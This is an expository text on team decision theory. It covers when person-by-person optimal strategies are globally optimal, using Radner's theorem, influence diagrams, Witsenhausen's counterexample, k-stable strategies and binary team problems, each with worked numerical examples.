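If both members lower their actions by $h$, the cost falls by $2h$, but if only one member does so, it rises by $2h$. The slope of the joint change is not the sum of the members' separate slopes, so Radner's proof does not apply.

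We can smooth the kinks by replacing each $|z|$ with $\sqrt{z^2+\varepsilon^2}$. Only $(0,0)$ is then stationary, and the theorem applies, but the method may need many updates to approach it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a start at $(1,1)$, at first each update moves one member to only about 0.0035 below the other, and the team needs nearly 300 updates to come close to $(0,0)$.

Changing all the policies together avoids the problem. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* works through an example of this approach with convex, piecewise-linear payoffs. For the cost above, the linear program minimizes $s + 3t$ subject to $-s \le u_1+u_2 \le s$ and $-t \le u_1-u_2 \le t$, and its solution has $(u_1,u_2) = (0,0)$.

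### Whole-number actions

Even with a smooth cost, a person-by-person optimum may not be the best strategy if members can choose only whole numbers. Suppose the cost is $4(u_1+u_2)^2 + (u_1-u_2)^2$. At $(1,-1)$ it is 4, and changing either action by 1 raises it to 5 or 13. The strategy is person-by-person optimal, but $(0,0)$ has cost 0. If fractions were allowed, the first member could lower the cost from 4 to 3.2 by choosing 0.6.

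De Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, became interested in such problems through computer networks, where each machine decides whether to run a task itself or pass it on. They knew of only two papers with conditions for a team strategy to be optimal, Radner's and the one by Krainak and colleagues, and both require continuous actions. In place of convexity they use multimodularity. For two members, consider three moves: the first member does one unit less, the second does one unit more, or one unit passes from the second member to the first. A cost is multimodular if, for any two of these moves $v$ and $w$ and any pair of actions $z$,

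$$f(z+v) + f(z+w) \ge f(z) + f(z+v+w).$$

In other words, having made one of the moves never makes another more costly. The cost in the example has this property.

When the cost is multimodular, a person-by-person optimal strategy may not be the best, but there are few joint changes left to check. Suppose neither member observes anything, and any change by one member alone would strictly raise the cost. Then the strategy is globally optimal if passing one unit between the members, in either direction, does not lower the cost. In the example, passing one unit from the first member to the second changes the strategy from $(1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$.

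De Waal and van Schuppen extend this check to a team with three equally likely states. One member cannot tell the first two states apart, and the other cannot tell the last two apart. A strategy consists of four whole numbers, so there are 80 other strategies in which each number differs by at most 1. If every change to a single number would raise the cost, the team needs to compare the strategy with only 12 of these neighbors. In all 12, the first member's numbers move in one direction or stay the same, while the second member's move in the other. If none of the 12 has a lower cost, the strategy is globally optimal. De Waal and van Schuppen could not easily extend the method to three members.

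### Limits on actions and private goals

Members' actions often have limits, such as a station's maximum output. At a limit, an action can be optimal even if the slope of the cost is not zero, as long as no permitted change would lower the cost. In an analysis that first appeared in August 2025, Xu and colleagues prove that person-by-person optimality still implies global optimality if each member has a separate range of choices and the shared cost is convex with a continuous derivative. Their model has no uncertainty, and their proof adds up the members' separate conditions.

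The range of actions allowed to each member must not depend on what the others choose. Suppose two members want to minimize $u_1^2+u_2^2$, and their actions must add up to at least 2. Neither can improve on $(2,0)$ by changing only their own action, even though the objective is 4 there and 2 at $(1,1)$.

Xu and colleagues also ask what happens when members pursue their own goals. Suppose the power stations know that demand is 1, and the team's cost is $(1-u_1-u_2)^2+u_1^2+u_2^2$, so the best choice is $1/3$ each. If each station counts the shortfall and its own effort but ignores the other's effort, both still choose $1/3$, because any change by one station affects its own cost and the team's cost equally. If each gives its own effort double weight, both choose only $1/4$. If neither can produce more than 0.2, both choose 0.2 in all three cases.

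When each member's action is a single number, Xu and colleagues give an exact condition for an equilibrium to be best for the team. For each member, the team's marginal cost must either be zero at the equilibrium or have the same sign near the equilibrium as the member's own marginal cost. At the limit of 0.2, both marginal costs are negative, so a higher output would lower the cost for both the team and the station.

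When the condition fails, the distance between the equilibrium and the team's best choice is at most the largest possible mismatch in marginal costs divided by a measure of how strongly the team's cost function curves. This bound was rather cautious in a simulation of four vehicles on a road network. In four cases, the true distance was between 0.17 and 0.58, while the bound was between 0.93 and 2.42.

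### Partially nested information

Radner's proof depends on observations staying fixed while policies change, which is not true of dynamic teams. Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu found an important exception, teams with partially nested information, in *Team decision theory and information structures in optimal control problems* (1972). Information is partially nested if, whenever one member's action affects what another sees, the second member also knows everything the first knew when acting.

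Suppose the second power station now sees $z_2 = x + v_2 + u_1$, which includes the first station's output, and also sees the first station's reading $y_1$. It knows the first station's policy, so it can work out $u_1$ from $y_1$ and subtract it from $z_2$. That leaves $x+v_2$, whatever the policy was. The second station therefore has the same information as in a static team where it sees both original readings, and Radner's theorem applies to that team. The best policies are

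$$u_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}y_1, \qquad u_2 = \tfrac{1}{18}y_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}z_2,$$

and the expected cost is $7/12$, or about 0.583. This lies between the cost when neither station sees the other's reading and the cost when both see everything. More generally, the best policies are linear whenever the observations are linear, the cost is quadratic and the uncertainty is normal, provided the information is partially nested. If the second station did not know $y_1$, it could not subtract $u_1$, and Witsenhausen's problem shows how much harder a team's task can then become.

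The person-by-person check has to be made on the static version of the problem. Suppose two members minimize $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, and the second sees the first's action. The first plans to choose 1, and the second plans to choose 0 after a 1 but 10 after anything else. The cost is 1, and neither member can lower it alone, because the second is already choosing 0 and would switch to 10 if the first chose anything else. In the static version, the first member's action gives the second no new information, so the second's policy is just a number, and only $(0,0)$ passes the check.

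In a deterministic system, observations reveal nothing new, so plans fixed in advance can do as well as plans that react to observations. Charalambous, Charalambous and Hadjicostis (2013) use this fact in *Team and Person-by-Person Optimality Conditions of Differential Decision Systems* to study systems that change continuously over time. Their optimality conditions are sufficient under global convexity.

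### Extremal decisions and soluble diagrams

In finite teams that maximize expected utility, the expected utility is usually not concave in the policies, even with perfect recall, so Radner's argument does not help. For LIMIDs, Lauritzen and Nilsson instead derive a guarantee from the arrows in the diagram.

A decision is extremal if, once we know what its decider saw and did, the other decisions and the observations behind them add no information about any utility the decision can affect. We can check this from the diagram's arrows alone, so it holds for any numbers the analyst puts into the diagram.

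An extremal decision has a policy that is best whatever the other policies are. For any given observation, the choice of action affects only the utilities downstream of it. The expected value of those utilities, given the observation and the action, does not depend on the other policies, so the actions always rank in the same order.

The other policies can still determine which observations occur. If an observation has probability zero, a single update gives no reason to prefer one action over another. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore start from the uniform strategy, which chooses every action with equal probability, though any strategy that gives every action some chance would also work. They point out that two results on decision networks, published by Zhang, Qi and Poole in 1994, are inaccurate because the results do not account for this problem with deterministic policies.

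Once the team has found the best policy for an extremal decision, it can fix that policy and treat the decision as a chance node. Another decision may then become extremal. If the team can repeat this until no decisions are left, the diagram is soluble. One pass of single policy updating in this order, starting from a fully random strategy, gives a globally optimal strategy.

*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2000) gives a short proof that every diagram with perfect recall is soluble. Whoever makes the last decision already knows all the earlier decisions and observations, so these provide no further information, and the last decision is extremal. After it becomes a chance node, the same argument applies to the decision before it.

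A problem can also be soluble when the decision maker forgets. In the earlier maintenance problem, forgetting the machine's history does no harm if the owner sees its true state each time. The shipyard problem, by contrast, has no extremal decision to start from, because profit depends directly on all three decisions and nobody sees the other two before acting.

The pig breeder's problem without records is not soluble either. The third month's test does not fully reveal whether the pig is ill, and the earlier treatments, which the breeder has forgotten, would give more evidence. The method still found the best strategy in the example, but the diagram alone does not guarantee that it will.

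Lauritzen and Nilsson make the problem soluble by letting the breeder also see the previous month's true health, test result and treatment. One backward pass then yields 732 kroner. No real breeder could see the pig's true health, so 732 is only an upper bound. We therefore know, without checking the other strategies, that the one worth 727 kroner is at most 5 kroner short of the best. The bound of 729 from full records is tighter, but the calculation grows rapidly as months are added.

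Some diagrams become soluble when we remove arrows. Once the breeder knows the pig's health last month, for instance, last month's test result is useless, so we can remove its arrow. Lauritzen and Nilsson give an algorithm that alternates between removing such arrows and looking for extremal decisions. It can reveal that a diagram has an easy solution even if no suitable order was visible at first.

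### Replies that are never used

Without a random start, the method can fail even on a solvable problem. In the two-person example, suppose the second member sees the first's choice and both always choose 0. Changing either policy alone doesn't improve the payoff, but the team gets 0.5 instead of 1. Replying to a 1 with 0 is a mistake, but it doesn't lower the payoff because the first member never chooses 1. The first member avoids 1 because the second would reply with 0.

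The mistake becomes clear when every action has some chance of being chosen. If the first member chooses 1 even one time in a hundred, the second does best to answer that choice with 1. The first member then gains by always choosing 1.

If the second member cannot see the first's choice, small chances of this kind do not help. The table shows where the method ends if both members start by choosing 1 with the same probability, whatever they see, and the second member updates first.

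| Initial probability of choosing 1 | Utility if the second member sees the first's choice | Utility if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Without the observation, "both 0" is a true coordination failure. The team's payoff falls if either member switches alone, so the team has to change both policies at once. With the observation, the team can improve by changing one policy at a time, without a loss at either step. The second member first corrects the unused reply, which leaves the payoff unchanged, and the first member can then switch and raise it.

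The order of updating matters too. Suppose the second member still sees the first's choice, but the team's payoff is now 1 if both choose 1, -1 if only the first does, and 0.5 whenever the first chooses 0. Both start by choosing at random. If the first member updates first, it settles on 0, which yields 0.5, because choosing 1 yields an average of 0. The second member then never sees the first choose 1, so it has no reason to change its random response to that choice. The team's payoff stays at 0.5. If the second member had updated first, it would have learned to match a choice of 1, and the first would then have chosen 1, for a payoff of 1.

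The shipyard also gets stuck at 10.8 when the West manager updates first, because the supervisor then always moves the equipment and West's reply to equipment left in place is never used. If we let the supervisor occasionally leave it in place, West does better to reject a high price when that happens. Once West makes that change, the supervisor does better by always leaving the equipment in place, and the team reaches 11.3. No theorem guaranteed that this would work, since the diagram is not soluble, but it takes little effort to try before searching for joint changes.

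## When actions carry information: Witsenhausen's problem

A member's action can also tell a later member something about the state. *A counterexample in stochastic optimum control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows that nonlinear policies can then do far better than linear ones, even when the system is linear, the cost quadratic and the uncertainty normal. Under those conditions, linear policies were already known to be best for a single controller who forgets nothing. Witsenhausen's example has only two controllers and one number to control, yet nobody has found the best strategy. The team minimizes a cost, so lower numbers are better throughout this section.

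### Two controllers and one number

The state $x_0$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees it exactly and changes it to $x_1$. The second sees $y = x_1 + v$, where the noise $v$ is normal with variance 1, and reports an estimate $u_2$ of $x_1$. The expected cost is

$$J = E\big[k^2(x_1-x_0)^2 + (x_1-u_2)^2\big].$$

The first controller knows the state but is penalized for changing it, while the second can act without penalty but has only a noisy observation of the state. Researchers usually test their methods on the case $k = 0.2$, $\sigma = 5$, which we use here unless stated otherwise.

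If the first controller leaves the state unchanged, the second has to estimate it from a noisy reading, and the cost is $25/26$, or about 0.962. If the first sets $x_1$ to 0, the second knows the state exactly, but the cost of the change is $0.04 \times 25 = 1$. If the second controller also knew $x_0$, the information would be partially nested and the cost would be zero, because the first could leave the state unchanged and the second could report it exactly.

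### Linear policies lead only to linear policies

Suppose the first controller uses $x_1 = \lambda x_0$. Then $x_1$ and $y$ are jointly normal, so the second controller's best estimate is linear:

$$u_2 = \mu y, \qquad \mu = \frac{25\lambda^2}{1+25\lambda^2}.$$

Now fix $u_2 = \mu y$. For a given $x_0$, the first controller minimizes

$$0.04\,(x_1-x_0)^2 + (1-\mu)^2x_1^2 + \mu^2.$$

This is quadratic in $x_1$ and is minimized at $x_1 = \lambda x_0$, with $\lambda = 0.04/\big(0.04+(1-\mu)^2\big)$. Both calculations allowed nonlinear replies, but the best reply was linear each time, so alternating improvement from a linear start produces only linear policies.

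A linear strategy is person-by-person optimal if $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy both equations. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, show that for $k\sigma = 1$, as here, the combined condition factors neatly:

$$(\lambda^2-\lambda+0.04)(\lambda^3+0.04\lambda-0.04) = 0.$$

It has three real solutions. When the second controller replies optimally, the cost is $(1-\lambda)^2 + 25\lambda^2/(1+25\lambda^2)$.

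| $\lambda$ | Cost of changing the state | Estimation error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 0.918 | 0.042 | 0.960 |
| 0.303 | 0.486 | 0.697 | 1.182 |
| 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |

The middle solution is unstable. From $\lambda = 0.5$, successive cycles give 0.678, 0.862, 0.939 and 0.955, approaching 0.958. From $\lambda = 0.2$, they give 0.138, 0.080, 0.051 and 0.043, approaching 0.042. Either way, the team ends at a cost of 0.96, barely below the cost of 0.962 when the first controller does nothing.

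Longer chains of controllers can have more linear solutions. Zhu and Başar add a middle controller who sees a noisy reading of $x_1$ and can change the state again, at a cost, before the last controller estimates it. Their numerical search over linear policies found three local minima. In the best one, with a cost of 0.901, the first two controllers share the work of changing the state. In the other two, each with a cost of 0.958, the first controller does either nearly all of that work or almost none. As they varied the variance of $x_0$, the lowest-cost solution changed abruptly at about 21.9 and again at about 28.2.

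### Where convexity fails

Setting the state to zero gives a cost of 1, and leaving it alone gives 0.962. The policy halfway between, $x_1 = x_0/2$, gives 1.112, which is higher than the average of the two, 0.981, so the problem is not convex in the policies.

The estimation error causes this. It is zero when $x_1$ is always 0 and rises quickly as $x_1$ begins to vary, but it never exceeds 1, because the second controller can always use $y$ as its estimate. Halving the state therefore reduces the error only slightly.

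Changing what the second controller sees shows that signalling is responsible. If the second controller sees $x_0+v$ instead of $x_1+v$, with the same cost function, the first controller's action no longer affects what the second sees, so Radner's theorem applies. The only person-by-person optimum then has $\lambda \approx 0.51$ and a cost of about 0.490.

Linear policies can still be optimal when controllers signal through their actions. In 1987, Bansal and Başar studied a family of similar problems and proved that linear policies are best if the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions (recounted in Lu and Li, 2026, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*). Witsenhausen's cost contains such a product, the term $-2x_1u_2$ in $(x_1-u_2)^2$.

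### A change that needs both controllers

At $\lambda = 0.042$, the first controller pushes every state almost to zero, which adds a large cost when the state is large. Suppose the controllers agree on an exception. Whenever $x_0$ is above 10 or below $-10$, which happens about 4.6 percent of the time, the first sets $x_1$ to 12 or $-12$, with the same sign as $x_0$. The second reports 12 when $y$ is above 6 and $-12$ when $y$ is below $-6$. The cost falls from 0.96 to about 0.715.

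Neither controller can lower the cost by adopting the exception alone. If only the first adopts it, the second still reports about 0.5 when $x_1$ is 12, and the cost rises to about 6.7. If only the second adopts it, the cost rises very slightly, because $y$ is almost never above 6 or below −6.

In the shipyard, West's better reply did no harm as long as nobody used it. Here every value of $y$ has some chance of occurring, so the second controller's new reply makes the expected result slightly worse, and the next update would remove it. Starting with policies under which every observation can occur helped in the solvable problems, but it doesn't help here.

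The exception still lowers the cost if we reserve it for even larger states and set $x_1$ to a larger value to match. We can make the exception as rare as we like, so there are better strategies arbitrarily close to $\lambda = 0.042$ if we measure the distance between policies by their mean-square difference. The strategy is therefore person-by-person optimal but not a local minimum. An argument in Lu and Li's proof shows that the same is true of $\lambda = 0.958$, though there the exception has to be far rarer to lower the cost.

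### From two values to many steps

In Witsenhausen's nonlinear strategy, the first controller sets $x_1$ to 5 when $x_0$ is positive and to $-5$ when it is negative. The mean-square change is $E(5-|x_0|)^2 = 50 - 50\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 10.11, which adds 0.404 to the objective. The second controller's best estimate of $x_1$ is $5\tanh(5y)$. This is nearly always close to 5 or $-5$, since the noise would have to exceed five standard deviations to reverse the sign of $y$, so the estimation error adds only about 0.00002.

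Alternating improvement can lower this cost further. When the second controller reports 5, the first should choose $x_1$ to minimize $0.04(x_1-x_0)^2 + (x_1-5)^2$, which gives

$$x_1 = 5 + \frac{x_0-5}{26}.$$

The flat step becomes slightly sloped, and the cost falls to about 0.389. Keeping the steps flat but moving them closer to zero also lowers the cost. Zhu and Başar report a cost of about 0.365 for the best pair of values.

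With more steps, the first controller doesn't have to move the state as far, but if the steps are too close, noise can make the second controller mistake one for its neighbor. Suppose the first controller rounds $x_0$ to the nearest multiple of 7 and the second does the same with $y$. The second controller then makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 3.5 in absolute value, which happens about once in 2,000 trials.

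| Strategy | Cost of changing the state | Estimation error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First controller does nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear strategy, $\lambda = 0.958$ | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Two values, 5 and −5 | 0.4042 | below 0.0001 | 0.4043 |
| Two values, 3.99 and −3.99 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Nearest multiple of 7 | 0.1633 | 0.0228 | 0.1861 |
| Four sloped steps on each side of zero | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

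Lu and Li credit Mitter and Sahai with showing, in 1999, that stepped policies can beat the best linear strategy by an arbitrarily large factor. For example, when $\sigma = 100$ and $k = 0.01$, the best linear strategy has a cost of 0.9999, while rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 has a cost of less than 0.001. Changing the state adds so little to the cost in this case that the first controller can use widely spaced steps.

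### How searches found the steps

*Iterative Source-Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Kron, Gattami and colleagues, 2012) lists the costs that successive searches reached. Deng and Ho searched among step functions and reached 0.1926. Baglietto, Parisini and Zoppoli approximated the policies with neural networks, reached 0.1701 and were the first to find that the steps may slope. In 2001 Lee, Lau and Ho reached 0.16731 with a search that assumed increasing policies and needed some manual adjustment. Li, Marden and Shamma, in *Learning Approaches to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games*, then lowered the cost to 0.16708 by treating a discretized version of the problem as a game whose players respond to a fading memory of past play.

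Kron and colleagues assumed nothing about the shape of the policies and used alternating best replies. They began with $k = 3$, where changing the state is penalized so heavily that the first controller barely changes it. They then lowered $k$ in stages to 0.2, starting each stage from the previous solution. They limited $x_1$ and $y$ to a grid, at first of 201 points and finally of 12,801, and used 400,000 random samples to represent $x_0$.

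Steps appeared when $k$ fell to between 0.6 and 0.4. Depending on the random samples, the final policy had three, three and a half or four steps on each side of zero, counting a step centered on zero as half. All three versions had a cost of about 0.1669, and the four-step version had the lowest, 0.16692462.

This search also began from a linear policy, since the second controller initially always reported 0. Exact best replies would have kept both policies linear at every value of $k$. The grid and the random samples must therefore have introduced the first small irregularities, which later updates enlarged into steps.

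Tseng and Tang (2017), in *A local search algorithm for the Witsenhausen's counterexample*, found the lowest cost so far, which still rounds to 0.167. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, explains the search, which also changes one policy at a time. For each observation, it adjusts the action slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. These adjustments alone tend to produce jagged policies, so the search also tries the actions that the policy takes at nearby observations. A state near the edge of a step can then jump to the next step instead of moving there through worse values. Tseng found these jumps more effective than the small adjustments. A later version, which gives more time to whichever kind of move is working better, ran 30 times faster with the help of a graphics processor.

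### How low the cost could be

To learn how much a strategy could still be improved, we need a lower bound on the cost of every strategy. Grover and Sahai derived one for a version in which the state is a long list of numbers, and their argument also works for a single number. Let $P$ be the mean-square change that the first controller makes to the state.

1. The root-mean-square size of $x_1$ is at most $5+\sqrt P$. Information theory limits how much such a signal can reveal through noise of variance 1, so no estimate of the original state $x_0$ can have a mean-square error below $25/\big(1+(5+\sqrt P)^2\big)$.
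2. The second controller estimates $x_1$, which differs from $x_0$ by $\sqrt P$ in root-mean-square terms. The root-mean-square error of that estimate is therefore at least

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{1+(5+\sqrt P)^2}} - \sqrt P$$

whenever this is positive.

Adding the first controller's cost, $0.04P$, and choosing the $P$ that minimizes the total gives a lower bound of about 0.028. The best known cost is six times as high. Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, derive a sharper bound for lists of any length. For Witsenhausen's original problem, they find numerically that evenly spaced steps never cost more than eight times the lower bound, whatever the values of $k$ and $\sigma$, whereas the linear strategies have no such guarantee.

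A convex relaxation would also give a lower bound. *An Optimizer's Approach to Stochastic Control Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2013) sets one up and describes its optimal value but does not solve it.

### When linear policies are best

An optimal strategy does exist, as Witsenhausen proved in 1968. Lu and Li have now determined exactly when it is linear. If $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, it is linear for every $k$. For larger $\sigma$, it is linear only if $k$ is at least

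$$k_c = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \qquad \text{where } \sigma^2q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1 \text{ and } 0<q<1.$$

For $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, nearly ten times the usual test value of 0.2.

Below the threshold, they prove that any linear strategy can be improved by a joint change for very large states, much like the exception at 10 and $-10$. On or above it, they compare the linear strategy with every possible distribution of $x_1$ and show that all the others perform worse.

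They also searched numerically at 192 combinations of $k$ and $\sigma$. The search found a strategy better than the best linear one at 39 of the 106 points below the threshold and at none of the 86 above it. Lu and Li note that it may have missed improvements that affect only rare states. Missed improvements of this kind may also explain why Kron and colleagues saw no steps until $k$ had fallen well below 1.98.

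Below the threshold, the ratio $x_1/x_0$ in an optimal policy keeps fluctuating between two different limits as $x_0$ grows. In a policy made of finitely many flat or sloped steps, the ratio converges because the last step continues forever as a straight line. So none of the stepped policies in the table can be exactly optimal. Lu and Li's result also rules out any formula built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms.

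*Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) shows that stepped policies can still come as close as we like to the lowest possible cost if the steps are fine enough and well chosen. For the usual test case, that minimum is between 0.028 and 0.167. Most searches since 2001 have found costs within 0.001 of one another, which suggests that the minimum is near the upper end of this range, but nobody has proved this.

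## Guarantees against changes by groups

Witsenhausen's two controllers have to change both policies together to lower their cost by much. A team can look for such improvements by searching over several policies at once. Including more policies in each search gives a stronger guarantee when the search stops, but each step takes more work. In this section the team again maximizes expected utility, except under "Yes-or-no decisions", where it minimizes costs.

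### k-stable strategies

Detwarasiti and Shachter call a strategy k-stable if no change to any $k$ of its policies raises expected utility. Policy-by-policy improvement leads to a 1-stable strategy. For a team with $n$ decisions, an $n$-stable strategy is globally optimal. If no team member makes more than two decisions, every 2-stable strategy is person-by-person optimal.

A $k$-stable strategy is also $m$-stable for every $m$ smaller than $k$. Changing $m$ policies is a special case of changing $k$ policies, in which $k-m$ of them stay the same, so if no change to $k$ policies helps, no change to $m$ policies can help either.

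If a finite team has only one m-stable strategy, that strategy is globally optimal. A finite team always has a globally optimal strategy, and no group of members can improve on it by changing their policies. That strategy is therefore m-stable, so it must be the only m-stable strategy.

This result is hard to use because the team has to rule out every other strategy. Replies that are never used also create ties. The shipyard has $4 \times 4 = 16$ optimal strategies, which differ only in which of four possible rules each manager would follow if the supervisor moved the equipment.

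### Groups of every size but one

Stability against large groups does not guarantee a good result. Suppose $n$ members each choose 0 or 1 without observing anything. The team gets 1 if all choose 1, 0.5 if all choose 0, and 0 otherwise. Starting from "all 0", if any group smaller than the whole team switches to 1, the choices are mixed and the payoff falls to 0. "All 0" is therefore $(n-1)$-stable, but it yields only half the best payoff. If we replace 0.5 with a small positive number $\varepsilon$, "all 0" is still $(n-1)$-stable, but the team misses nearly all of the best payoff.

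The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a related idea, strong equilibrium, in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players of any size can change their strategies together so that every member of the group gains. Many games have no strong equilibrium, including the prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect but both would gain by cooperating instead.

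A joint strategy is a strong equilibrium if no group of members can all gain by changing their policies together. Team members share one payoff, so a joint change helps all of them or none. Since the whole team counts as a group, a strategy is a strong equilibrium exactly when it is globally optimal. A finite team always has a globally optimal strategy, so it always has a strong equilibrium. If each member makes one decision, $k$-stability is the same requirement limited to groups of at most $k$ members.

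### Searching over chosen groups

Detwarasiti and Shachter generalize policy-by-policy improvement to a method they call strategy improvement. The analyst divides the decisions into non-overlapping groups. The method then finds the best joint policies for each group in turn, holding all other policies fixed, and stops when a full cycle changes nothing. It reduces to single policy updating if every group contains one decision, and to listing every strategy if one group contains them all.

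The guarantee covers only joint changes within the chosen groups. Suppose four members play two separate games of Hi-Lo, member 1 with member 3 and member 2 with member 4. The team starts at "all 0", where it scores 0.5 in each game instead of 1. If the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, neither group can improve the score, because any change would cause a mismatch with the other group. If the groups are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, each pair can switch together, and the team reaches a total of 2.

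Checking every group of a given size avoids guessing, but the work grows quickly. If each decision has $M$ deterministic policies, a group of $k$ decisions has $M^k$ joint policies. For ten decisions with 16 policies each, there are 11,520 joint policies to compare across all pairs, nearly half a million across all groups of three, and more than a trillion for all ten decisions together. We can reduce the work somewhat by listing the joint policies of only $k-1$ decisions in a group and computing the last decision's best reply separately for each observation. The work still grows exponentially with $k$.

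Searching over larger groups does not solve the problem of unused replies. Suppose the shipyard's two managers form one group and the supervisor acts alone. If everyone starts at random and the supervisor updates first, moving the equipment is worth 4.45 and leaving it in place is worth 4.2, so the supervisor moves it. The managers then find their best joint policies for that case, which yield 10.8. Their replies to equipment left in place are never used, so they have no reason to change them from random, and the supervisor keeps moving the equipment.

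If the managers update first, the supervisor is still choosing at random, so the equipment may stay or move. The managers therefore find the best joint reply to each case. These replies yield 11.3 if the equipment stays and 10.8 if it moves, so the supervisor then leaves it in place.

### Policies that are best whatever another member does

We know in advance that this second order will work. The managers see what the supervisor has done, so their best joint replies do not depend on the supervisor's policy. The team can find the best pair of rules for each of the two equipment positions and then let the supervisor choose between the positions. This takes 16 comparisons for each position instead of 512 in all.

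Detwarasiti and Shachter use a similar idea to guarantee stability for some groups while updating only one decision at a time. They call decision A strategically irrelevant to decision B if, with all other policies fixed, A has a policy that is best whatever B's policy is. West's decision is strategically irrelevant to the supervisor's but not to East's, because whether West should accept a price depends on how East will respond to a price that West cannot see. The supervisor's best choice depends on both managers' policies.

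The arrows in the diagram alone show these relationships, whatever the probabilities and utilities. Detwarasiti and Shachter find them with the Bayes-Ball algorithm, which takes time proportional to the size of the diagram. They first remove arrows that carry no useful information, since this can only make more decisions strategically irrelevant to one another.

Their method, uniform strategy improvement, changes only how the team calculates each update. When the team updates a decision, it assumes for that calculation that every other decision to which this one is strategically irrelevant is made uniformly at random. It uses the current policies for the remaining decisions. In the shipyard, each manager therefore plans for both positions of the equipment, even if the supervisor's current policy is always to move it.

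An update cannot lower the team's expected utility, because West's new policy is best for every policy the supervisor might have, including the current one. It also protects the team against joint changes. Write $\delta_D$, $\delta_W$ and $\delta_E$ for the policies of the supervisor, West and East when the method stops. For any other policies $\delta_D'$ and $\delta_W'$,

$$EU(\delta_D',\delta_W',\delta_E) \le EU(\delta_D',\delta_W,\delta_E) \le EU(\delta_D,\delta_W,\delta_E).$$

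The first inequality holds because $\delta_W$ is best whatever the supervisor does, and the second because $\delta_D$ is the supervisor's best reply to the managers. So the supervisor and West cannot improve the strategy by changing both their policies, even though the method never searched over their joint policies. The same argument applies to the supervisor and East.

The same guarantee holds for a larger group if its decisions can be ordered so that each is strategically irrelevant to all earlier ones. Detwarasiti and Shachter give an example with four decisions and thirteen uncertainties, where the method achieves joint optimality for two overlapping groups of three decisions. If all the decisions can be ordered this way, the result is globally optimal. This is true of every soluble diagram and of some others. The method works whichever decision it updates first.

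### The shipyard under the uniform method

In Detwarasiti and Shachter's version of the shipyard, West's ship earns 11 at a high price and 9 at a low one, and East's earns 19 at a high price and 1 at a low one. Building both ships costs an extra 15. Moving the equipment lowers each ship's earnings by 2 but reduces the extra cost of building both to 6.

The table follows the uniform method from a random start, with West updating first, then East, then the supervisor.

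| Update | New policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Everyone chooses at random | 4.33 |
| West | Accepts any price | 5.95 |
| East | Accepts only a high price | 10.75 |
| Supervisor | Moves the equipment | 10.8 |
| West | Rejects a high price if the equipment stays | 10.8 |
| East | No change | 10.8 |
| Supervisor | Leaves the equipment in place | 11.3 |

Single policy updating would have stopped after the supervisor's first update. With the uniform method, West then corrects the unused reply, which lets the team escape the person-by-person optimum.

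Detwarasiti and Shachter found that the uniform method reaches 11.3 from a random start in all six update orders, including the four in which single policy updating stops at 10.8.

That success still depended on the start, because nothing guarantees that the two managers won't need to change their policies together. Suppose the supervisor moves the equipment, and the managers then follow their best policies for that case, which yield 10.8. If the equipment stayed, West would reject every price and East would accept every price. Each of these replies is best given the other, because a second ship is never worth the extra 15 if East builds at any price, and East should take any profitable order if West never builds. But together the two replies yield only 6.4.

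The uniform method leaves this strategy unchanged, and the strategy is 2-stable. If the supervisor and one manager change policies, the team can get at most 6.4 with the equipment in place, because the other manager's reply has not changed. If the two managers change together, the team can get at most 10.8, because the supervisor still moves the equipment. Only a change by all three can raise the team's expected utility to 11.3.

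### Yes-or-no decisions

Bauso and Pesenti (2012), in *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions*, study groups in problems where each member chooses 0 or 1, such as whether a warehouse should reorder stock. They minimize a cost, so lower numbers are better in this subsection. Member $i$ adds $b_i$ to the cost by choosing 1, and two members $i$ and $j$ add a further $a_{ij}$ if both choose 1. The total cost is

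$$J(x) = \sum_i b_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} a_{ij}x_ix_j.$$

When team members take turns improving their choices, each knowing the others' current choices, they reach the best joint choice from every starting point if and only if it is the only person-by-person optimum. Bauso and Pesenti know of no easy general way to recognize cost functions with this property. One case that is easy to check is when each member's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

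They also give a test for groups of $m$. Suppose a candidate solution is for everyone to choose 1. (If it is not, we can exchange the labels 0 and 1 for some members.) Suppose also that any change by fewer than $m$ members would raise the cost. Now take any group $S$ of exactly $m$ members who all currently choose 0. If they all switch to 1, the cost changes by at most

$$\sum_{i \in S} b_i + \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,j \in S}} a_{ij} + \sum_{k \notin S} \max\Big(0, \sum_{i \in S} a_{ik}\Big).$$

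The last sum allows for the worst possible choices by everyone else. If the whole expression is negative for every group of $m$, the candidate is globally optimal.

Any joint choice other than the candidate can be improved by a group of at most $m$ members. If at least $m$ members choose 0, some group of $m$ can lower the cost by switching to 1. If fewer than $m$ choose 0, they can all switch to 1 and reach the candidate, which by assumption has a lower cost. The candidate is therefore the best joint choice, and a search over groups of up to $m$ members will reach it from every start because it cannot stop anywhere else.

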